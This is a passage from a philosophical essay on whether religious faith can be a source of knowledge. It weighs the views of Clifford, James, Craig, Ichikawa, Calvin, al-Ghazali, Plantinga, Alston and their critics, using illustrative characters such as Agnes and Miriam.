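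He also argued that some evidence comes only to those who commit themselves first. A man who refuses to be friendly until others prove that they like him will never find out whether they would have liked him. God might likewise show himself only to people who commit themselves first. If so, no one who followed Clifford's rule would ever get the evidence it requires.

This is a good objection to waiting for proof, but Clifford had already partly answered it. He said that it is often our duty to act on probabilities, before the evidence justifies belief, because acting is how we get more evidence. Miriam, the organist who can't tell whether there is a God, follows this advice when she prays every night without deciding beforehand what she will find.

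The friendly man can see the people he hopes to befriend, but Miriam is making the first move toward somebody who may not exist, so she has to be careful about what she counts as a reply. Suppose that if there were a God, 60% of people who prayed as she does would come to feel God's presence. If 60% would also come to feel it without a God, simply because they expected to, then the feeling is no evidence. If only 20% would, the feeling should triple her odds, raising her confidence from 50% to 75%. People in rival religions also report that their commitment brought them confirmation, which suggests that expectation explains a good deal.

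If the experience is good evidence, Miriam learns about God from the experience itself. Her commitment put her in a position to have it, much as climbing a hill puts someone in a position to see the sea. James's reply therefore narrows the argument. It gives people a reason to commit, and it may even show that they can't get the evidence any other way, but they still need the experience to learn about God.

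James also had in mind cases where believing something helps make it true. The friendly man's confidence that people will like him may make them like him. Whether there is a God doesn't depend on what anyone believes, so this can't help with Miriam's question.

### Faith as a way of trusting

Craig accepts the conclusion of these arguments. In Christian Today's *William Lane Craig explains Christian thinking to atheists*, he replies to Boghossian that faith is "a way of trusting something", not a way of knowing it. In his view, people first find out by reliable means that something is true and then put their trust in it. Vischer compares this to sitting on a chair. Christian Research Institute's *Street Epistemology* adds that Boghossian's other definition, "belief without evidence", puts faith in the wrong category, since trust may involve beliefs but isn't itself a belief.

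This works well as an answer to Boghossian. Craig concedes that faith isn't a route to knowledge but denies that this harms religion. Sitting on a chair isn't a way of finding out whether it is sound, either. But Craig still has to show that there are reliable ways of finding out that Christianity is true. He thinks there are, and has spent much of his career arguing for them.

Craig's reply to Kyle, a doubting Christian, is harder to reconcile with that order of events. Kyle thought that such a demanding religion ought to meet a very high standard of evidence. In Reasonable Faith's *Dr. Craig's Amazing Admission Part One* (2022), Craig recalls that when he first heard the Christian message, as a schoolboy, he thought it would be worth believing if there was one chance in a million that it was true. He says he lowers the standard of evidence where Kyle raises it, because eternal life would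 be an infinite benefit and the sacrifices of being a Christian are finite. Craig agrees that this is essentially Pascal's wager.

He distinguishes practical reasons for believing something from reasons to think it true, and he says he has plenty of the second kind as well. His example of a practical reason is a patient with advanced cancer who has a better chance of surviving if she believes that she will. Suppose he is right, and believing raises her chance from 20% to 40%. She has an excellent reason to believe that she will live, if she can manage it, but she doesn't know that she will. Similarly, if Christianity had one chance in a million of being true, nobody would know that it was true, however much they had to gain by believing it.

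Other religions can offer infinite rewards too. Craig answers that we can ignore those with a negligible probability, such as the worship of Zeus or Odin, and that the wager still works with two or three serious candidates. But if a negligible chance is too little for Zeus, it is hard to see how one chance in a million could be enough for Christianity.

Craig also concedes less than he seems to. He believes that the Holy Spirit gives Christians a fundamental assurance that their faith is true. Nelson's *Knowing vs. Showing* summarises his position as that Christians *know* Christianity is true through this inner witness, and use evidence only to *show* that it is. Agnes could accept this and change her answer to the publican from "by faith" to "by the Holy Spirit". The publican would want to know, as Locke did, how she tells the Holy Spirit from her own strong feelings.

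### Faith in perception, logic and induction

Ichikawa argues that everybody relies on faith, including people who think they have none. His example is the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass-floored bridge that hundreds of thousands of people have crossed safely. A visitor who knows it is safe may still be terrified, and she shows faith if she walks out anyway. Ichikawa therefore rejects the idea that faith always goes beyond the evidence. Roughly, he thinks we call it faith when people rely on their judgment despite doubts that we would regard as natural in their position.

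Philosophers can raise such doubts about nearly everything. Suppose someone knows that Sandy is in Europe, and that if Sandy is in Europe, he isn't at home. She concludes that he isn't at home. A sceptic asks why she should trust this form of reasoning, called modus ponens. She can prove that it never leads from truths to a falsehood, but the proof will use modus ponens. Induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past, has the same problem. It has worked very well so far, but as Hume noticed, that is a reason to rely on it in future only if induction is already trustworthy. We also can't check our senses without using them. Ichikawa thinks it is reasonable to keep trusting all three, and that it would be a fault to refuse.

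The physicist Sean Carroll calls this an abuse of language in Preposterous Universe's *Faith and Epistemological Quicksand*. Science rests on assumptions, he says, but scientists can test them and would give them up if nature turned out to be lawless. Someone who thinks God put a belief directly into her mind has no way to find out if she is wrong. Boghossian makes a broader claim in CrossExamined's *The 'Impossible Conversation' No One Saw Coming with Dr. Peter Boghossian* (2026), that people with no way of correcting their beliefs will inevitably believe more and more falsehoods.

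The lack of checks doesn't show that faith is unreliable, since a clock that nobody checks may keep perfect time. But the clock's owner has no protection if it goes wrong. One of Carroll's readers said that believers can check their faith by reading scripture, studying philosophy or talking to people who disagree. Another replied that these are mostly ordinary methods of reasoning. The second reader seems right about philosophy and conversation, but reading scripture is a test only for someone who already trusts it.

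Ichikawa's examples refute one form of the argument against faith, which rejects any source of belief that people can't justify to an outsider without relying on it. That rule would reject logic and eyesight along with religion. But he doesn't think his account vindicates every faith, because bad methods can support themselves as well as good ones can. For example, the rule that the future will be *unlike* the past has constantly failed so far, so the rule itself implies that it will succeed from now on. Plantinga raises a similar worry about his own view with the Great Pumpkin, a being that a character in the *Peanuts* comic strip expects every Halloween. If Christians may believe in God without argument, it isn't obvious why somebody else couldn't believe in the Great Pumpkin the same way.

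Ichikawa answers that some starting points are reasonable and others aren't, whether or not the people who use them can tell. He thinks that belief in God needs independent evidence, and he admits that he can't prove this to Plantinga without assuming something Plantinga denies. This is honest, but it leaves the publican and Agnes with very little to say to each other.

They can still compare her faith with his eyesight. When people from all over the world look at the same church clock, they nearly always agree about where its hands are. They could have disagreed, so their agreement is evidence that their eyesight is reliable. People who rely on faith often disagree about what God is like, and about whether there is one God, or many, or none. Agnes could explain the difference by saying that most people's sense of God is faulty, as eyesight can be. To show that this is more than a possibility,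 she would need to explain what this sense is and how it lets people perceive God.

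## The case that faith can be knowledge

Some religious thinkers hold that people have a sense of God, which would give Agnes the explanation she needs. They see faith as a kind of knowledge rather than a way of getting it.

The sixteenth-century Protestant reformer John Calvin defined faith as "a firm and certain knowledge of God's benevolence towards us", which he said rests on God's promise in Christ and which the Holy Spirit reveals to the mind and seals on the heart. Calvin thus claimed more for faith than Aquinas, who placed it below knowledge. But he distinguished this knowledge from the understanding people have of things they can see and touch. In the *Institutes of the Christian Religion*, he wrote that believers are sure of something they cannot comprehend, and that they understand more through this certainty than their natural powers could teach them about any human matter.

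The part about the heart means that believers welcome what they know, unlike Dora, who doesn't welcome what she knows about the wells. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on faith, this account holds that people trust and obey God because of their faith, and that trust and obedience are not part of faith itself.

### Al-Ghazali's light

The Persian theologian al-Ghazali (1058–1111) described a higher source of knowledge more than four centuries before Calvin. In *Deliverance from Error*, which appears in W. Montgomery Watt's *The Faith and Practice of Al-Ghazali*, he recalls noticing as a boy that Christian children grew up to be Christians, Jewish children Jews and Muslim children Muslims. He wanted knowledge that didn't depend on his upbringing and left no room for error. He was certain, for example, that ten is more than three. If a man denied it and turned a stick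 into a snake to prove his point, al-Ghazali would wonder how the man had done it but would not doubt the arithmetic.

At first only his senses and self-evident truths seemed to meet this standard. Then he began to doubt his senses, because a star looks no bigger than a coin, but astronomers can prove it is bigger than the earth. If reason could correct his eyes, perhaps something higher could correct his reason, as waking up corrects a dream. No argument could cure this doubt, because he would have to trust his reason to follow the argument. He believed God cured it directly. An extract in New Learning Online's *Al-Ghazzali on the Sources of Knowledge* describes "a light which God the Almighty throws upon the heart", and treats intelligence as only one stage in the growth of human perception.

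Al-Ghazali ranked three ways of grasping religious truths. The lowest is accepting them on hearsay, the next is proving them, and the highest is experiencing them. A sober doctor can define drunkenness perfectly, but a drunk man knows it in another way. Islamic writers make a similar distinction with three phrases from the Qur'an, which they often explain with the example of a fire. One person has heard about the fire, a second sees it, and a third is burning in it.

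The light clearly gave al-Ghazali psychological certainty. If it came from God, it also gave him knowledge, but a passing mood might have ended his doubts too.

### Plantinga's model

Alvin Plantinga's *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000) contains the most detailed modern account of how such an experience could give people knowledge. Plantinga calls the account a model because it describes how believers could know that there is a God but doesn't prove that they do. The basic version applies to Jews and Muslims as well as Christians, as Christianity Today's *Epistemology for Saints* (2002) points out.

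In the section *Presentation of the Model*, Plantinga supposes that God has given people a *sensus divinitatis*, Calvin's term for a sense of divinity. Experiences such as seeing the night sky or a tiny flower, feeling guilty, or being in danger set it off. Suppose Agnes looks up at the stars on her way home and finds herself believing that God made them. The belief comes to her much as the answer comes to someone who tries to remember what she had for breakfast. She hasn't inferred from the sky's beauty that it must have a maker, which Plantinga thinks would be a ridiculously weak argument. Philosophers call such a belief basic, meaning that the person doesn't hold it on the evidence of other beliefs.

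A basic belief can still be a bad one. To have warrant, Plantinga's word for what turns true belief into knowledge, it must meet several conditions:

- The person's faculties are working properly. Grief, rage or ambition can interfere with them.
- They are working in a suitable environment. Good eyes are not much use in thick fog.
- The part of their design that produced the belief aims at truth. A patient's confidence that she will recover might come from a mechanism that aims at survival instead.
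- The design is a good one, so that beliefs formed in this way are very likely to be true.

In Plantinga's model, God designed the sense of divinity to give people true beliefs about him, and it usually succeeds when it works properly. On this model, Agnes's belief about the stars has warrant, and it is knowledge if she holds it strongly enough. She doesn't need to have heard of the sense of divinity, just as a child can remember breakfast without a theory of memory.

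Her belief that the dead will rise needs more than this, because people don't learn Christian doctrine by looking at the stars. Plantinga therefore extends the model. In the extended version, sin has damaged the sense of divinity, and God's response includes the Bible and the work of the Holy Spirit, who repairs the damage and lets people see that the Bible's teachings are true. Beliefs formed this way are also basic, and they can have warrant for the same reasons.

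### What Plantinga concludes

Plantinga concludes only that belief in God probably has warrant if there is a God, and probably doesn't if there isn't. He doesn't argue that the model is true. In *Preliminaries*, which introduces the extended version, he explains that he knows of no argument for Christianity likely to convince people who don't already accept it.

Plantinga begins with the possibility that there is no God. A false belief can have some warrant when a good faculty is working at its limit, as when a walker thinks she sees horns on a distant goat. But a sensible walker would say only that the goat looks as if it has horns, and many believers are much more certain of God than that. He also points out that a process is reliable only if it would usually produce true beliefs in situations similar to the actual one. If there is no God, a world with a God would be enormously different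 from ours, so belief in God would be false in all the similar situations too.

If a loving God exists, he would want people to know him and would probably have given them a way to do so. The faculties that lead people to believe in him are probably the ones he meant for this. Plantinga admits that this isn't a proof, because God might have given people a faculty for knowing him that always fails, while another faculty, meant for something else, malfunctions and makes them believe in him. Their belief would then be true by luck, as Smith's is in Gettier's example.

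Plantinga uses this result against critics who say they don't know whether there is a God, but do know that it is irrational to believe in one. He calls an objection to the truth of a belief *de facto*, and an objection to its rationality or warrant *de jure*. In *The de Jure Question is not Independent of the de Facto Question*, he argues that critics can't show that belief in God lacks warrant without showing that it is false, for example by arguing that a good God would not allow so much suffering. He allows that someone may still find an objection that avoids this problem.

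Plantinga's argument connects how confident someone is that there is a God with how confident they should be that a believer knows it. It doesn't give anyone a reason to be more confident that there is a God. Suppose the chance that Agnes's belief in God has warrant is 90% if there is a God and nearly zero if there isn't. Miriam, who is 50% confident that there is a God, should then be about 45% confident that Agnes knows it (0.5 × 0.9). For someone who is 2% confident, the figure is about 1.8%.

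The case that faith can be knowledge also doesn't apply equally to every believer. If Walter believed in God only because the factory's owner was an atheist, his belief would come from a grudge even if God existed.

Chan and Standefer (2025), in *Should atheists be worried about modal Calvinist epistemology?*, challenge a stronger claim that they draw from Calvin and Plantinga: if God exists, he has probably given everyone such good grounds for belief that nobody can reasonably fail to believe. They answer that "probably" allows exceptions, and that our world already looks like one. Many thoughtful, decent people don't believe, some devout people search for good grounds and find none, and whether people ever hear about God depends heavily on where and when they are born.

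Suppose that of every 100 ways the world could be with a God in it, 90 include clear signs for everybody and 10 don't. If we learn that many honest people see no signs, then either our world is one of the 10 or there is no God. The 90% figure then gives us no reason to think that belief is well supported in our world.

Plantinga would explain unbelief as a fault in the sense of divinity. He doesn't have to blame Miriam for it, any more than we blame people for being colour-blind, though he would call her failure to believe irrational, meaning that some faculty isn't working properly. This explanation is possible, but nothing about Miriam suggests a fault except that she isn't sure. Chan and Standefer's argument is weaker against the narrower claim that people who *do* believe have warrant, since God might have given only some people a working sense of him.

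### Comparing religious experience with the senses

The American philosopher William Alston compared awareness of God with seeing, hearing and touching. In his account, which Plantinga quotes, perceiving something means that it presents itself to a person as being a certain way. You can think about the desk in front of you with your eyes closed, but when you open them, the desk presents itself to you. Alston thought God can be present to people in a similar way, often without any image or sound. Miriam might feel that someone loving is in the church with her, although she sees only empty pews.

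Critics object that nobody can check religious experiences independently. Alston thought this was a double standard, because the senses can't be checked independently either. Critics also point out that religious experiences are rarer and less detailed than visual ones, but a source can be reliable even if it provides little information. For example, a person with a poor sense of smell may still be right whenever she smells smoke.

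Alston thought the conflict between religions was the hardest problem for his view, because sight seldom leads people to disagree in the way religious experience does.

Alston's question also differed from Plantinga's. He asked whether it is sensible in practice for people to keep forming beliefs in this way. Plantinga (1995), in *What's the Question?*, complains that this question is ambiguous and, on one reading, too easy to answer, because it may be sensible for people to trust an experience they can't help trusting, even if it misleads them.

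Plantinga's own model doesn't require people to perceive God. Someone who feels guilty may find herself believing that God disapproves without feeling that he is present. So believers who have never had what they would call a religious experience could still know that there is a God.

### The Great Pumpkin and its son

Plantinga answers the objection about the Great Pumpkin in *Son of Great Pumpkin?*. Nearly everyone accepts that some beliefs, such as memories of breakfast, don't need arguments, but nobody concludes that this is true of all beliefs. If there is no Great Pumpkin, nobody has a faculty designed for knowing about him.

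Basic beliefs also remain open to criticism. Plantinga imagines seeing what looks like a sheep in a field. The farmer tells him there are no sheep there, but that a local dog looks just like one from the road. He should then stop believing that he saw a sheep, even though he hadn't reached the belief by argument.

The philosopher Michael Martin offered a better version of the objection, which Plantinga calls Son of Great Pumpkin. Martin accepted that Christians wouldn't have to regard voodoo as rational, but argued that followers of voodoo, and people who believe in fairies or a flat earth, could defend their beliefs exactly as Plantinga defends his.

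Plantinga agrees that followers of voodoo could sincerely and blamelessly say that their beliefs were basic and warranted, but that wouldn't make what they said true. If voodoo began as a mistake and parents taught it to their children, the children's beliefs would lack warrant, because people can't pass on warrant they don't have. In that case, if Christianity is true, its followers could have warrant while the followers of voodoo had none, even though both gave the same defence.

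This answers Martin's argument, but only by supposing that Christianity is true and voodoo false. Plantinga also concedes that Jews, Muslims, and some Hindus and Buddhists could probably say the same. *Knowledge by Presence and the Rationality of Belief in God* (2026) reassesses Plantinga's view using the work of Mulla Sadra, a seventeenth-century Persian philosopher, and Chan and Standefer mention recent discussions of Islamic and Hindu versions of it.

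Hojjati (2025), in *Plantinga and the Great Pumpkin Revisited*, restates the objection using these rivals instead of pumpkins. A devout Hindu might claim to have a faculty that produces belief in Vishnu as spontaneously as the sense of divinity produces Agnes's belief. Each could attribute the other's disagreement to a malfunctioning faculty. Hojjati argues that such explanations protect believers from criticism they ought to take seriously when it comes from people as intelligent and well informed as they are.

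Hojjati is right that "your faculty is faulty" is a poor reply when the other person can say the same with equal reason. But the model doesn't require Agnes to reply that way. Plantinga allows evidence to defeat basic beliefs, so she can accept his account of warrant and still treat her cousin's disagreement as a reason to think again.

### Whether believers can tell that they know

Even if Agnes has a working sense of divinity, Plantinga's model gives her no way to find out whether she does. Philosophers such as Anthony Kenny, John Bishop and Imran Aijaz have argued that believers therefore can't satisfy themselves that they are entitled to their faith. If God exists, Agnes's experience is good evidence that he does. But she can rely on that evidence only if she is already entitled to believe he exists, which is what she wanted to establish.

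Believers make this demand too. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on faith notes that Jews, Christians and Muslims deeply fear idolatry, giving their lives to something that doesn't deserve it. So they have a religious reason to ask whether the God they worship is the true one.

Plantinga can answer that knowing something doesn't require knowing that one knows it. If it did, small children would know almost nothing. He also thinks a believer who has carefully considered the objections and still finds it obvious that there is a God isn't being irresponsible. Both points seem right, but the first doesn't help anyone who has started to wonder, and the second would apply equally to a careful person whose religion was false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the epistemology of religion reports Richard Swinburne's related complaint that Plantinga largely ignores whether religious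 beliefs are probable on all the evidence.

The case would be stronger if there were some other reason to think that people have a sense of divinity. *Religious hinge epistemology* (2026) concludes that there are no non-religious reasons to think so. Van Eyghen, in *There Is No Sensus Divinitatis*, thinks there are no good reasons at all, and argues that God's nature makes him more likely to make himself known in other ways.

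In *Reforming reformed epistemology*, McAllister and Dougherty avoid the problem by not appealing to a special faculty. They suggest that people pick up on the support that ordinary experiences and background knowledge give to claims about God, without putting it into words. It then simply seems to them that there is a God. Similarly, a doctor may see that a patient is seriously ill before she can say which signs told her.

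This version is easier to believe, since people do respond to evidence they can't describe. But it gives up some of the independence from argument that made Plantinga's model attractive. Agnes has picked up on evidence only if the stars and the flowers support the claim that there is a God, and philosophers have argued for centuries about whether they do.

### Natural explanations and conflicting experiences

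Critics have often tried to explain religious belief without appealing to God. *Reformed Epistemology and Naturalistic Explanations of Religious Belief* (Baker-Hytch, 2014) lists some classic attempts. Hume attributed it to a tendency to see human qualities in nature, Marx thought religion consoled the poor for their suffering, and Freud thought people wanted a heavenly father once they realised their fathers couldn't protect them from everything.

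A natural explanation of a belief doesn't by itself defeat it. Scientists can explain eyesight in terms of light and nerves, but this gives nobody a reason to distrust it, because the explanation shows how the things in front of us affect what we see. Freud's explanation is more threatening because a wish for a father could make people believe in God whether or not God existed. If Agnes learned that such a wish fully explained her belief, she would have a defeater for it.

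Plantinga can reply that Freud's explanation is complete only if there is no God. If there is one, he might have given people this wish so that they would look for him. Dawes and Jong disagree that critics must first show Christianity is false. In an abstract that the blogger exapologist posted as *Dawes and Jong on Defeating Christians* (2014), they argue that critics could attack warrant directly by offering a more plausible account of what causes the belief and showing that the cause is unreliable.

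Dawes and Jong seem right that this could work. We can discover that a clock is unreliable without knowing the time, for example by finding that its hands are loose. But the argument needs similar evidence that people form their belief in God in an unreliable way. Describing how they *might* have come to believe in God if he didn't exist isn't enough.

Baker-Hytch looks for this kind of evidence in the cognitive science of religion, which studies the mental processes behind religious belief. He thinks most such arguments fail, and that the strongest one starts from the fact that the same processes produce incompatible beliefs in different cultures. Even if it succeeds, he argues, it doesn't undermine the core beliefs that people in any culture are naturally disposed to hold, such as that there is a personal creator who cares about right and wrong. People could know these things if God exists.

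On this view, Agnes might know that there is a creator without knowing that the dead will rise, since she learned the second from her church and would probably not have believed it if she had grown up elsewhere. Plantinga would say that the Holy Spirit makes the difference. But a Muslim or a Hindu would dispute that part of his model, and it is the part for which Agnes has the least evidence apart from her own conviction.

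Other people's conflicting religious experiences can weaken Agnes's belief without refuting it. Her cousin's mother-in-law feels the presence of Vishnu when she prays. She is more like a second passer-by, who is just as sure that the animal is a dog, than like the farmer, who knows what is in his field. Her testimony should normally make Agnes less confident, but it needn't change her mind.

### Faith as the source or the result

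If Plantinga's model is true, and Agnes's belief came about as it describes, her faith belongs in the bottom row of the table, alongside Dora's knowledge of the solvent. It would belong there because of how it came about, not because of its strength. A second churchwarden could be just as certain and not know, if he believed only to please his wife.

Strength would still matter somewhat, because Plantinga thinks that a belief counts as knowledge only if it is held strongly enough. If Agnes came back from a wedding in her cousin's family no longer sure that her religion was right, she might stop knowing that the dead will rise, even if the Holy Spirit had shown it to her. The vicar might know that the dead will rise while sincerely denying that he knows it.

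This is less of a break with Aquinas than it sounds, because Aquinas had a much stricter standard for knowledge. Plantinga could agree that faith doesn't meet that standard. He claims that faith can be knowledge in the same sense that people know what they had for breakfast.

It is less clear whether faith would be the source of the knowledge or the knowledge itself. Calvin defines faith as the knowledge itself, with the Holy Spirit as its source. On that definition, Agnes's answer to the publican, "By faith," would explain nothing, as if Dora had said she knew about the solvent by knowing about it. But Plantinga also lists faith, together with the Bible and the work of the Holy Spirit, as the source of warrant for Christian belief. He may be using "faith" as we use "memory", which can mean either the power of remembering or something remembered.

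If "faith" means the whole process by which the Holy Spirit brings people to believe, Agnes can properly say that she knows by faith, if such a process exists. If it means confidence or commitment, she can't, because people can have plenty of both without the Holy Spirit's help. Al-Ghazali used separate words for accepting religious truths on hearsay, which he called "faith", and experiencing them directly, which he called "taste".
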